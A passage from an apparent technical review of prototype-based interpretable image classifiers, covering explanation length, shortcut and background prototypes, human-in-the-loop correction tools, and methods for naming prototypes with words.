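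The softmax makes it harder for several prototypes to respond to the same position, but doesn't rule it out. Five prototypes could each score 0.2 there, and rescaling would make up for the low values. In practice, the softmax reduces this overlap, and it also raised accuracy on birds from 82.0% to 85.6%.

Prototypes at different positions can still represent the same concept. A bird's head often covers at least four positions of a 7 × 7 grid, so four prototypes on one head could get a perfect score. Two useful concepts can also share a position. A birdwatcher distinguishes a long beak from an orange beak, but a rule that keeps prototypes apart in the photograph discourages the network from learning both. A rule that keeps prototypes at right angles is an equally poor fit for concepts such as "crown" and "red crown", which people distinguish easily although one includes the other.

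### Which matches guarantee the prediction

A network without duplicate prototypes can still give explanations that are too long or incomplete. ProtoPNet's users usually see only the ten highest-scoring prototypes, but the other 1,990 also contribute to the prediction. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, asked how many matches a user must see before the prediction is certain. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's latent patches that guarantees the same label for every image that shares them.

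They illustrate the problem with a network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. The names of the prototypes are there only for the reader:

| Prototype | Score in the photograph | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
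| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor's total is 47 and the royal's is 115, so the network classifies the photograph as a royal penguin. An explanation that lists only the best match would contain just the royal's beak, with a score of 8. But a second photograph could have the same best match and score 6 for the emperor's beak and 7 for its neck patch. The emperor would then win 137 to 115, although the explanation "because of the royal's beak" would fit both photographs equally well.

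To find a sufficient list, the algorithm adds prototypes in order of their scores and checks the worst case each time. For a predicted class $c$ and a rival $k$, the smallest possible lead is

$$\sum_j (w_{cj}-w_{kj})\,s_j^{*}.$$

For a prototype on the list, $s_j^{*}$ is its actual score. The user knows only that the others score no higher than the lowest score on the list, so the algorithm gives them that score if they count toward the rival class and zero if they count toward the predicted class. With the royal's beak alone, the smallest possible lead is 80 − 80 − 80 − 16 = −96, so the prediction is not certain. Adding the emperor's neck patch limits every remaining score to at most 3, and the smallest lead becomes 80 − 30 − 30 − 6 = 14, so two prototypes are enough. The second one counts against the prediction, but its modest score means that no other evidence for an emperor can be strong.

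Soria and colleagues found that explaining a trained ProtoPNet's prediction took an average of 239 prototypes for birds, 288 for flowers, 78 for cats and dogs, and 25 for cars. The average was below ten only for handwritten digits. They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. An average above ten doesn't show that nearly every list must exceed ten, especially for cars, where correctly classified photographs needed an average of 12.3. The worst case is also extreme, because it assumes that every prototype favoring the rival reaches the highest permitted score at once, and perhaps no bird photograph has that combination of scores.

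Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, used a milder test, keeping only the highest-scoring prototypes and checking whether the network gave the same answer. In the penguin example, the royal's beak alone would pass, since it gives a total of 80 to 0. ProtoPNet often kept its decisions with few prototypes. ProtoPool kept only 12% of its decisions with the top ten, and 39% with 100 of its 202. So a network with a short list of prototypes may use a large part of that list for every photograph.

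The ranking of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool reverses when the prediction has to be guaranteed. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, extended the method to networks with other similarity measures and found these average list lengths:

| Network | Birds | Cats and dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 99 | 199 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | – | – |
| TesNet | 58 | about 16 | 295 |
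| Gaussian prototypes | 95 | 63 | 257 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 131 | 135 |

ProtoPool has an advantage in this test because it is a smaller network, with fewer unlisted prototypes that could change the result. Perpendicular prototypes, which TesNet uses, don't reliably shorten the lists, since TesNet needed the longest one for flowers. List lengths also vary widely between photographs. TesNet's lists for birds had an average length of 58 and a standard deviation of 156, so a few very long lists must raise the average considerably.

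The method can also use the distances between prototypes. If a patch is 0.1 from prototype A, and A is 0.9 from prototype B, the patch must be between 0.8 and 1.0 from B. One listed match thus limits the scores of many others. For correctly classified pictures in CIFAR-10, this reduced the average explanation from 36.9 prototypes to 6.6 pairs of a patch and a prototype. For birds, it still took 671 pairs when the network was right, and all 98,000 pairs the network had compared when it was wrong.

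Soria, Chihani and colleagues suggest treating a long explanation as a warning sign, because wrong predictions needed longer explanations on every dataset where they had examples. They concede that explanations with thousands of entries are too long to read. The top ten entries may still be a fair summary for someone who only wants to know what mattered most, provided the display also shows how much of the total they contribute.

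### How many prototypes to learn

No one knows how to determine the best number of prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues describe a tradeoff between small sets, which are easier for people to look through, and large ones, which allow the network to learn more meaningful prototypes. Merging, pooling and trees reduce the number, but they do not determine how far to reduce it.

Carretero and colleagues trained OPAL with different numbers of prototypes per class:

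| Prototypes per class | Birds | Cars | Cats and dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.3% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 89.6% | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 85.6% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| 10 | 84.5% | 90.2% | 92.6% | 95.3% |

Accuracy hardly changes between three and ten prototypes per class, so it is a poor guide for choosing a number in that range. The pictures of the prototypes were more informative, because they showed that with ten per class, a few landed on places with little meaning, including the background, presumably because the class had no more distinctive parts. Three per species would still leave 600 prototypes for CUB, which is a long list.

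These numbers apply to networks whose backbone adapts to the prototypes. Ten prototypes per species were far too few with the unchanged backbone that Janusz and colleagues used, so the right number depends on the backbone's features as well as on the birds.

The right number of prototypes probably also differs from species to species, since a plain black crow has fewer distinctive parts than a patterned warbler. OPAL gives every class the same number, which Carretero and colleagues list as a limitation. AMP can keep more prototypes for some classes than for others, but someone still has to choose how much to subtract from the weights at each step, and a larger amount leaves fewer prototypes. Jia and colleagues examined this setting using accuracy and automatic scores, but did not test which number of prototypes people could name most easily.

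## Background and shortcut prototypes, and correcting them by hand

A prototype can differ from every other prototype and match the same thing in every photograph, yet represent part of the background, such as a branch. ProtoPNet's training loss has no term for whether a patch belongs to the bird. If most photographs of a species show it over the sea, a prototype of the sea has a low cluster cost. If few other species appear over the sea, its separation cost is low too. The risk is greatest for species that look almost alike but live in different places, because the background may then separate them better than the plumage does.

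A shortcut is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but not in general. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) list sky, sea, foliage and text printed on X-rays among the shortcuts that become prototypes. To find the bird species most affected by background, they trained ProtoPNets on whole photographs and on birds without their backgrounds, then tested both on photographs with backgrounds shuffled between species. On the five species where the background mattered most, an ordinary ProtoPNet learned prototypes of branches for two and of sky for a third.

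Some background prototypes are legitimate. Snow is good evidence that a photograph shows winter but poor evidence that it shows a wolf, and birdwatchers use habitat to help identify species. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on where people will use the classifier, and the training labels don't include that information.

### What automatic pruning removes

ProtoPNet automatically prunes a prototype if its nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the prototype shows background.

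But the pruning rule tests whether a prototype is specific to its class, not whether it shows a bird. It removes a patch of blue sky that could be behind any species but keeps a clump of reeds that appears behind only one, since all the nearest patches come from that species. Pruning therefore keeps the backgrounds that work best as shortcuts. It can also delete a prototype for a nameable concept that several species share, such as a blue belly.

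### A clear prototype of the wrong thing

A prototype can have an obvious meaning and still be irrelevant to the task. When trained on photographs of skin lesions, PIP-Net learned a prototype for colored patches that appear only beside benign lesions. The prototype matches these patches consistently, but they have nothing to do with the disease. Because PIP-Net's weights are never negative, the prototype can only add to the "benign" score, so a malignant lesion photographed next to a colored patch would get a higher "benign" score than the same lesion without one.

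The error is easy to find in this case because the prototype can be named. A doctor who sees that the network relies on colored patches knows that something is wrong, but could miss the same shortcut if the prototype were vague.

Medical datasets are prone to shortcuts because they often take their positive and negative images from separate sources, as Vasconcellos and colleagues (2025) explain in discussing earlier work on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Any difference between the sources, such as the labels printed on the images, then predicts the diagnosis. Bontempelli and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on 250 positive X-rays from one collection and 7,390 negative ones from another. On X-rays from two further collections, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.26 out of 1.

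### Forbidding some prototypes and keeping others

Bontempelli and colleagues' tool, ProtoPDebug, lets a person correct such a network in rounds. In each round she sees every prototype on the training images it matches best, five for birds and ten for X-rays. If a highlighted area looks like a shortcut, she forbids it, either for one class or for all of them. ProtoPDebug cuts out the area that contains 95% of the activation and stores its features as a forbidden patch. She can also mark good patches to keep. Training then continues with two additional loss terms:

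$$L_{\text{forget}}=\frac1v\sum_{y}\max_{\mathbf p\in\mathbf P_y,\;\mathbf f\in\mathbf F_y}s(\mathbf p,\mathbf f),\qquad
L_{\text{keep}}=-\frac1v\sum_{y}\min_{\mathbf p\in\mathbf P_y,\;\mathbf g\in\mathbf G_y}s(\mathbf p,\mathbf g).$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $s$ is the similarity score, and $\mathbf F_y$ and $\mathbf G_y$ are the forbidden and good patches for class $y$. Suppose one of five species has a prototype at a squared distance of 0.001 from a forbidden branch. With ProtoPNet's formula the score is 6.81, which adds 6.81/5 ≈ 1.36 to the first term. Moving the prototype to a squared distance of 1 reduces this contribution to 0.14. The term still applies in later rounds, so the branch can't easily return as a prototype.

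With ProtoPDebug, a person needs to forbid a branch only once for the correction to apply to every photograph. An older method, IAIA-BL, requires her to mark the irrelevant pixels in each photograph. The revised version of the ProtoPDebug paper compares the two methods on five bird species, with colored squares added to the training photographs of three. Given one marked example of each square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs. IAIA-BL did worse, even with marked pixels for every training photograph. However, ProtoPDebug sometimes learned a prototype of water, which nobody had forbidden.

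The next test used the five species with misleading natural backgrounds. In each round, ten new online participants judged whether each highlighted patch covered part of the bird or almost only background. They took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. After the first corrections, the network replaced some of the old shortcuts with new ones, such as the sea, but after the second round no prototype needed correcting. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69. One species improved from 0.67 to 0.93, but another only from 0.51 to 0.52. Activation precision, which measures how much of a prototype's activation falls on the bird, rose from 0.68 to 0.90.

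This network had only ten prototypes, so each participant had about five minutes of work per round. At the same pace, checking the 2,000 prototypes of a full ProtoPNet would take nearly 17 hours per round.

The second loss term may also encourage prototypes that mix different parts and duplicate one another. As the formula is written, it raises the lowest score between any prototype of a class and any good patch. If a user approves a head and a wing, it pulls every prototype of that species toward both. After the corrections, the two prototypes of each species had activation precisions within 0.01 of each other. This could be a coincidence, but it would be expected if they had become near-copies.

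On the X-rays, the researchers corrected the prototypes themselves, and four rounds of corrections raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54. The improvement is large, but the result is still poor. The test set contained 597 positive and 1,147 negative images, so if the F1 score refers to the positive class, a classifier that called every image positive would get 0.51.

### Learning what people prefer

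In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to rate prototypes from 1 to 5, because a yes-or-no verdict can't express that one prototype is somewhat better than another. The rating depended mainly on how much of the highlighted area covered the bird, and workers could add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the body part was. Six workers rated each of 700 photograph-prototype pairs.

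From 500 of these ratings, the researchers trained a reward model, a separate network that predicts how people would rate a prototype's match in a given photograph. It learned from comparisons. If it gives two matches rewards of $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that people prefer the first is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} .$$

The model picked the preferred match 90.1% of the time on held-out ratings. It can rate any number of prototypes without further human work.

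The method, called R3, uses these rewards in three steps:

1. Reweighting moves poorly rated prototypes toward better patches. It maximizes the sum of $r/(100\,d^2+1)$ over the photographs of a species, where $d$ is the distance from the prototype to its nearest patch. At a squared distance of 0.01, moving all the way to a patch with a reward of 0.8 gains 0.4, while for a reward of 0.1 the gain is only 0.05.
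2. Reselection replaces the worst prototypes. If all of a prototype's nearest patches show sky, reweighting has no good patch to move it to. R3 instead tries random patches from photographs of the same species until one has a high enough average reward.
3. Retraining adjusts the whole network to its new prototypes, using ProtoPNet's original loss.

The results on birds, with ten prototypes per species, show why the third step is necessary:

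| Backbone | Accuracy before | After steps 1 and 2 | After retraining | Activation precision before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.6% | 50.4% | 79.6% | 63.1% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7% | 58.1% | 80.2% | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 56.4% | 80.3% | 71.5% | 83.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 54.7% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 89.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8% | 62.8% | 79.5% | 82.6% | 87.6% |

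Accuracy collapses when the prototypes move but the rest of the network stays fixed, then recovers with retraining. Although the original loss does nothing to stop background prototypes from returning, activation precision hardly fell during retraining and often rose. Li, Netzorg and colleagues conclude that there is no lasting tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability. The results for birds are consistent with this, although part of the accuracy gain may come from the extra training alone.

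The reward model rates one photograph at a time, so a prototype that matches a head in one photograph and a wing in the next can get a high reward in both, even though it has no consistent meaning. Li, Netzorg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that several highly rated prototypes sometimes converge on the same part.

### Splitting a mixed prototype in two

Deleting a prototype that responds to both heads and wings would remove two useful concepts, so YoursProtoP (Michalski and colleagues, 2025) separates them instead. It works on a trained PIP-Net. Each prototype in a PIP-Net is one output channel, which a kernel (a short list of weights) computes from the backbone's features.

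To find prototypes that mix concepts, YoursProtoP takes the patches that activate a prototype most and links every two whose features have a cosine similarity above a threshold. It then looks for cliques, groups in which every patch is linked to every other. For example, three head patches might have similarities of about 0.9 to one another and two wing patches a similarity of 0.85, while the highest similarity between a head patch and a wing patch is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.7, the heads form one clique and the wings another, and the separation between them is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A prototype is a candidate for splitting if it has two separate cliques of at least two patches each, and candidates with the widest separation come first. YoursProtoP chooses the threshold that maximizes the total separation over all prototypes.

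It then copies the prototype's kernel and class weights, creating two identical prototypes. PIP-Net's softmax makes them share the score, so if a head patch originally scored 0.9, each copy now scores about 0.47.

**Training the copies apart.** Everything except the two kernels stays frozen. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the scores of the two copies. The loss for a patch depends on its group:

$$L=\begin{cases}-\log p_1 & \text{for a head patch,}\\[2pt] -\log p_2 & \text{for a wing patch,}\\[2pt] 2\sum_{i=1}^{2}\max\{0,\,-\log(1-p_i)-0.1\} & \text{for any other patch.}\end{cases}$$

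For the head patch, the loss starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.05 if the first copy's score rises to 0.95. The second copy's score is then at most 0.05, because the scores at one position add up to 1. The last line keeps both copies from responding to unrelated patches, but allows scores up to about 0.1. Finally, YoursProtoP resets the two prototypes' class weights and trains them for one pass through the data.

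The two groups can come from the automatic search or from a user, who labels each patch as concept A, concept B or something else. On CUB, Michalski and colleagues split the ten worst prototypes automatically. The average purity of these prototypes rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and the network's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Since no user was involved, the purity gain supports the splitting method but doesn't show that human feedback helps. The network has hundreds of other channels, so the stable accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds with exactly known parts, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased, and most of the improvement in purity came from the first few splits.

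Human feedback came in with a study of 54 online participants, 18 for each of three datasets. They decided whether each of ten suspicious prototypes was inconsistent, labeled the patches of those that were, and compared the original with the results of a split based on their own labels:

| | Birds | Cars | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Judged more consistent after the split | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
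| Agreement between participants on labels | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Agreement with the automatic groups | 92% | 78% | 54% |
| Average time, in minutes and seconds | 6:09 | 9:45 | 7:58 |

Participants evidently preferred the groups that the splits produced. But they were judging the outcome of their own instructions and saw no random split for comparison. They also never had to name concepts A and B, so a person might separate two groups easily without having a word for either.

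YoursProtoP splits a prototype into only two concepts at a time. Michalski and colleagues suggest splitting a prototype repeatedly if it contains more than two, and they suspect that such prototypes explain the low agreement on cats and dogs.

### Removing prototypes without retraining

ProtoPDebug and R3 both require retraining the network, which makes it hard for a user to experiment with corrections. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) avoid retraining by preparing many good networks in advance. A Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform almost equally well on a task. Finding every such ProtoPNet is infeasible, so their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and varies only the final layer's weights.

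Let $\mathbf w^*$ be the best weights and $\ell(\mathbf w^*)$ their loss on the training data. Near this minimum the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl, and the weights with a loss of at most $\theta$ satisfy

$$\tfrac12(\mathbf w-\mathbf w^*)^{\top}\mathbf H(\mathbf w-\mathbf w^*)\le\theta-\ell(\mathbf w^*),$$

where the matrix $\mathbf H$ describes how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. These weights fill an ellipsoid. Removing a prototype means requiring its weight to be zero, which cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid. Every point in the slice is an acceptable network without that prototype. If the slice misses the ellipsoid, the user learns that she can't remove the prototype without exceeding the permitted loss.

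Suppose two prototypes usually respond together, each has a weight of 1, and changing the weights by $a$ and $b$ raises the loss by $(a+b)^2+0.02(a-b)^2$. Setting the first weight to zero and leaving the second alone raises the loss by 1.02. Also raising the second to 2 reduces the increase to 0.08, so a limit of 0.1 would allow the removal. Something similar happened in a real network, where removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, quite different one.

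To save memory, Proto-RSet restricts each prototype to counting toward its own class. With 200 species, this makes $\mathbf H$ 40,000 times smaller. Preparing the set took less than 20 minutes in all 18 combinations of dataset and backbone, and each later removal took at most a few seconds.

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on a bird classifier with deliberate shortcuts. They added a colored square to every training photograph of 100 species, with a different color for each species, and asked 31 online participants to remove the prototypes that showed squares. They then applied the same removals with other methods:

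| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Setting the weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Setting them to zero and refitting the final layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

Proto-RSet was fast and predictable. Refitting the final layer preserved accuracy about as well, but did not guarantee that the unwanted prototypes' weights stayed at zero. With one participant's feedback, squares dominated 6.3% of the remaining prototypes after ProtoPDebug and 0.5% after Proto-RSet.

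However, accuracy did not improve, even though the photographs used to measure it contained no squares. This is probably because Proto-RSet doesn't change the backbone. If the squares kept the backbone from learning to distinguish two species by their plumage, deleting prototypes won't fix that. The remaining prototypes may also depend on squares outside the areas they highlight. ProtoPDebug can change the backbone, which makes it slower and less predictable, but it may repair the features themselves.

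The guarantee also has a drawback. It limits the loss on the training data, so the better a shortcut works on those data, the harder it is to remove. For this reason, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues raised the permitted increase in loss from 10% to 20% for the study with squares.

Their second test shows how difficult this can be. A network for seven kinds of skin lesion had 21 prototypes, ten of which either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. It flagged the tenth as required, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They present this as a useful warning against an unreasonable change. But the prototype appeared to depend on something other than the lesion, and the test images may contain the same shortcut as the training images. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that the network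 needs the prototype but doesn't establish that a doctor should rely on it.

### When a correction makes things worse

A feature that confuses people may still be useful. Li, Netzorg and colleagues note that ProtoPNet can use texture and contrast in ways that aren't obvious to people, and that a reward model may penalize it for doing so. In bird photographs, retraining made up for the loss of such features, perhaps because birds have many other distinguishing marks. If a disease has only one faint sign, the network might have no other feature to use. The loss would matter most where people hope to learn something new from the network.

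Users also make mistakes, and evidently remove more prototypes than they need to. In the study with colored squares, the researchers had identified 27 prototypes that clearly depended on the squares, but participants removed an average of 80.8. Some of the others may have depended partly on the squares, since the researchers used a strict criterion and excluded anyone who removed more than two prototypes from photographs without squares.

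The display can also cause mistakes. ProtoPDebug shows activation maps enlarged in ProtoPNet's usual way. Xu-Darme and colleagues found with ProtoTree that this method can make good prototypes look like background, and a careful user who trusted such maps would forbid those prototypes.

Someone could also deliberately give false feedback, for instance by forbidding the network to use the one sign that reveals a disease. Bontempelli and colleagues recommend giving only trusted people access to the tool, which also protects private information in the training images. Restricting access doesn't help against honest errors, or when the trusted people lack the relevant expertise. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues describe their own corrections to the skin-lesion network as non-expert.

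All these methods rely on people being able to interpret the prototypes they see. Elhadri and colleagues point out that ProtoPDebug and R3 both need unambiguous prototypes, because a person can't sensibly forbid or rate something that represents several concepts. Bontempelli and colleagues reply that projection already makes prototypes understandable, but projection only supplies a picture, which a person still has to interpret. Their bird experiment went smoothly partly because participants only had to tell bird from background. YoursProtoP users have a harder task because they must recognize the concepts within a mixture. They agreed on only half of the labels for cats and dogs, so what a corrected prototype represents may depend on who corrected it.

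## Tying prototypes to words

A user of YoursProtoP can split a mixed prototype without having a word for either half. Several research groups have tried to supply the words, whether by looking for a name after training, training prototypes on attributes that people have labeled, or building prototypes from phrases. To compare these approaches, imagine a prototype in a bird classifier whose best-matching patches all seem to show black wings.

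### Finding a name after training

Naming a finished prototype requires a feature space that pictures and phrases share. CLIP, a pair of networks for images and text, provides one. Training on captioned pictures places each picture near its caption in that space, so researchers can measure how close a patch of a photograph is to a phrase such as "black wing".

In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) used such a space to name prototypes that their network had learned without class labels or text. DisParQ divides each photograph among at most 16 of its 1,024 prototypes, assigning each position to exactly one. A separate appearance code records how the part looks in that photograph. A simple classifier identified 89.4% of the birds in CUB from this description alone, compared with 90.4% for the backbone's own features.

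For the black-wing prototype, their simplest naming method would work like this:

1. Collect the regions that DisParQ assigns to the prototype in a set of training photographs.
2. Run the photographs through a CLIP-based network and average its features, first within each region and then over all regions.
3. Compare the average with 102,171 words and phrases, and take the closest.

If a prototype's similarities were 0.30 for "wing", 0.31 for "black wing" and 0.32 for "crow", its name would be "crow". This could easily happen if most of the photographs show crows.

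Pardyl and colleagues also trained small networks that predict the CLIP features from the prototype, with or without the appearance code. To score a name, they checked whether it was closer to the region's annotated label than to any other label in the dataset. There were 40 part labels in one dataset and 20 object labels in the other, plus "background" in each. The table shows how often the right label came first, for one DisParQ trained on ImageNet and another trained on PartImageNet, a dataset with annotated parts:

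| Source of the name | Parts, ImageNet model | Parts, PartImageNet model | Objects, ImageNet model | Objects, PartImageNet model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over regions | 15.3% | 23.2% | 30.1% | 41.3% |
| Prototype and appearance code | 23.7% | 21.7% | 53.1% | 61.5% |
| CLIP features of the region itself | 29.8% | 26.0% | 73.8% | 80.2% |

Across all methods and models, names derived from the prototypes matched the part label in 12% to 32% of regions and the object label in 28% to 62%. Both rates are far above chance, which is about 2% for parts, but most part names still did not match the label.

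The last row suggests that the prototypes are not the main obstacle. Even when the CLIP-based network named each region directly, it found the right part less than a third of the time, although it did well on objects. Captions probably mention whole animals more often than their parts. The test may also be too strict, because one of the part labels is "quadruped head", which few people would call a leopard's face. On the other hand, the same text network both chose the names and scored them, so it could score its own mistakes as correct.

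The appearance code helped much more with objects than with parts. DisParQ's prototype for quadruped heads covers tigers, leopards and domestic cats, and the code separates them. A name that uses the code can therefore change from one photograph to the next, so it may describe the match well but doesn't name the prototype.

In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) had a different difficulty in naming the directions learned by their Concept Foundation Model. The model rebuilds the CLIP features of each patch by adding up about 12 of its 8,192 directions. These directions need names for the same reason that prototypes do, although they are not copies of training patches. Training makes the early directions capture coarse content, while later ones add only the missing detail. The word closest to the direction for baked potatoes was "Inspiron", the name of a line of laptops.

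Their solution is to add the directions of the concept's parents, the more general concepts that are active wherever it is active. If $\mathbf d_j$ is the direction of concept $j$, $\mathbf b$ a constant vector and $\mathbf t_v$ the text features of phrase $v$, the name is

$$\underset{v}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \cos\Big(\mathbf d_j+\sum_{i\to j}\mathbf d_i+\mathbf b,\ \mathbf t_v\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the parents $i$. As a toy example, leave out $\mathbf b$ and put "potatoes" at (1, 0), "baked potato" at (0.8, 0.6) and "Inspiron" at (0, 1). If the direction for baked potatoes is (0, 0.75), it points exactly at "Inspiron". Adding the parent gives (1, 0.75), which points exactly at "baked potato".

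Wittenmayer and colleagues tested the names by asking online workers to describe about 900 concepts in one or two words. The answers were closer in meaning to the assigned names than to randomly drawn ones. They also had a language model judge whether each image contained the ten things named for it. The names were 42.8 percentage points more accurate than random names, compared with 26.2 and 20.4 points for two earlier methods. But random names are a weak baseline, and the second test only checked whether the named thing was somewhere in the image. A concept named "grass" would pass on a photograph of a cow in a field even if it responded to the cow's legs.

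The method always returns the closest phrase, even when none fits well. Some names were close but wrong, such as "accessory fruit". Others came from what Wittenmayer and colleagues call lexical gaps. When a concept stood for a shape or texture that has no word, the method gave it the name of an object with a similar shape, such as "pigs knuckles".

People can name the prototypes instead. In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), pathologists named concepts in microscope images of tissue after seeing the ten patches that activated each concept most. Unlike a search for the nearest phrase, this method lets a pathologist decline to name a pattern, but it takes an expert's time.

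### Training prototypes on labeled attributes

Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* that naming prototypes after training is intractable for medical images, where the differences are subtle. Their network and two others give every prototype its name before or during training. All three borrow from the concept bottleneck model, which first computes a score $\hat c$ for each attribute on a fixed list and then predicts the class from these scores alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes the two steps as $\hat c=g(x)$ and $\hat y=f(\hat c)$. People label the attributes in the training images, so the unit for "black wing" learns from photographs labelled by whether they show black wings.

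The idea of learning one prototype per attribute predates these networks. *On the Element-Wise Representation and Reasoning in Zero-Shot Image Recognition* (2024) surveys its use in recognizing classes from descriptions, without training photographs of those classes.

*Exploiting Interpretable Capabilities with Concept-Enhanced Diffusion and Prototype Networks* (Carballo-Castro, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) assigns ProtoPNet's prototypes to attributes instead of species. For each of 112 bird attributes, the network learns ten prototypes for its presence and ten for its absence, 2,240 in all. The cluster cost now requires every photograph marked "black wing" to have a patch near one of the ten black-wing prototypes. The network predicted 86% to 88% of the attributes correctly, compared with 96.1% for an ordinary network. The gap was smaller on a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, where the network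 scored 84% to 89% and the ordinary network 90.1%.

These percentages make the network look better than it is, because many attributes are rare. Only 6.4% of the training photographs show yellow wings, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right about 94% of the time for that attribute. The prototypes for absence are also hard to interpret. A photograph without black wings must have a patch near some "no black wing" prototype, but that patch could show a brown wing, a leg or a piece of sky, so the label gives the user little idea of what to look for.

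*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) gives each prototype a picture and a list of attributes. The network cuts an image into parts, compares each part with all prototypes, and passes on the attributes of those that match. Suppose a part matches three prototypes with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and those prototypes have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of showing a black wing. The probability that the part shows a black wing is then 0.63 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.80, which the network rounds to "yes".

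A table of all prototypes with their attributes serves as the network's dictionary. If only two prototypes have the attribute "black wing", the network treats anything that looks like either prototype's picture as a black wing, and anyone can check whether the label fits those pictures. The network draws each prototype as a picture and then encodes the picture again, so that the prototype's numbers contain no information that is missing from the picture.

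The table shows the results for birds and for photographs of celebrities:

| Network | Bird attributes | Bird species | Face attributes | Face classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 64.5% | – | 84.7% |
| Concept bottleneck | 89.9% | 63.6% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Prototype-grounded network | 90.0% | 63.4% | 78.5% | 83.0% |

The attribute scores are balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to images with and without the attribute, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would score 50%. Adding prototypes evidently reduces accuracy only slightly. The species scores are low by current standards, but the ordinary network's score is low too.

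For birds, however, Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole photograph as a single part. A user would see an entire bird labeled "black wing", among other attributes, and could confirm that the wing is black but not that the match depended on it. Prototypes also pass on all their attributes together. One face prototype is labeled "heavy makeup", "no beard" and "pale skin", so a new face that matches it mainly because of pale skin may also be labeled "heavy makeup".

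The dictionary is most useful for finding errors. Colamonaco and colleagues trained the network on colored digits with some wrong labels, which produced prototypes whose labels did not fit their pictures. Deleting these prototypes raised attribute accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabeling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. An ordinary concept bottleneck has no pictures that would reveal such errors.

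Huy and colleagues' network has prototypes for small regions of medical images, although doctors label only the image as a whole. For each finding $k$, such as fluid in the lung, the network first learns a heat map $\mathbf m^k$ and uses it to average the patches:

$$\mathbf v^k=\sum_{h,w}\operatorname{softmax}_{h,w}(\mathbf m^k)\,\mathbf z_{h,w}.$$

The patches where the map is strongest dominate the average. Further training pulls these averages toward prototypes of the same finding and away from prototypes of other findings. A chest X-ray might then score 0.85 for lung fluid and 0.88 for an enlarged heart, two findings that together suggest pulmonary edema. Across three medical datasets, the network outperformed earlier interpretable methods by up to 4.5%.

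The labels don't mark where the fluid is, so the heat map can highlight anything that tends to appear in the same X-rays. A prototype trained under the label "lung fluid" can therefore have that name without showing lung fluid, so someone has to check it. Huy and colleagues let doctors inspect the finished prototypes and discard shortcuts.

All this requires attribute labels. CUB has about 3.7 million, and few other datasets have anything similar. Colamonaco and colleagues suggest that vision-language models, which process images and text together, could supply the labels instead. That would reduce the cost of labeling, but the meaning of "black wing" would then depend on the model's mistakes.

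### Building prototypes from phrases

Another approach starts with text and aligns the images with it. In *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026), each class has a handwritten list of phrases. The method turns each phrase into a vector of length 1 with CLIP's text network, then averages the vectors and rescales the result to length 1 to get the class's prototype. A loss term keeps the learned description of the class consistent with this prototype.

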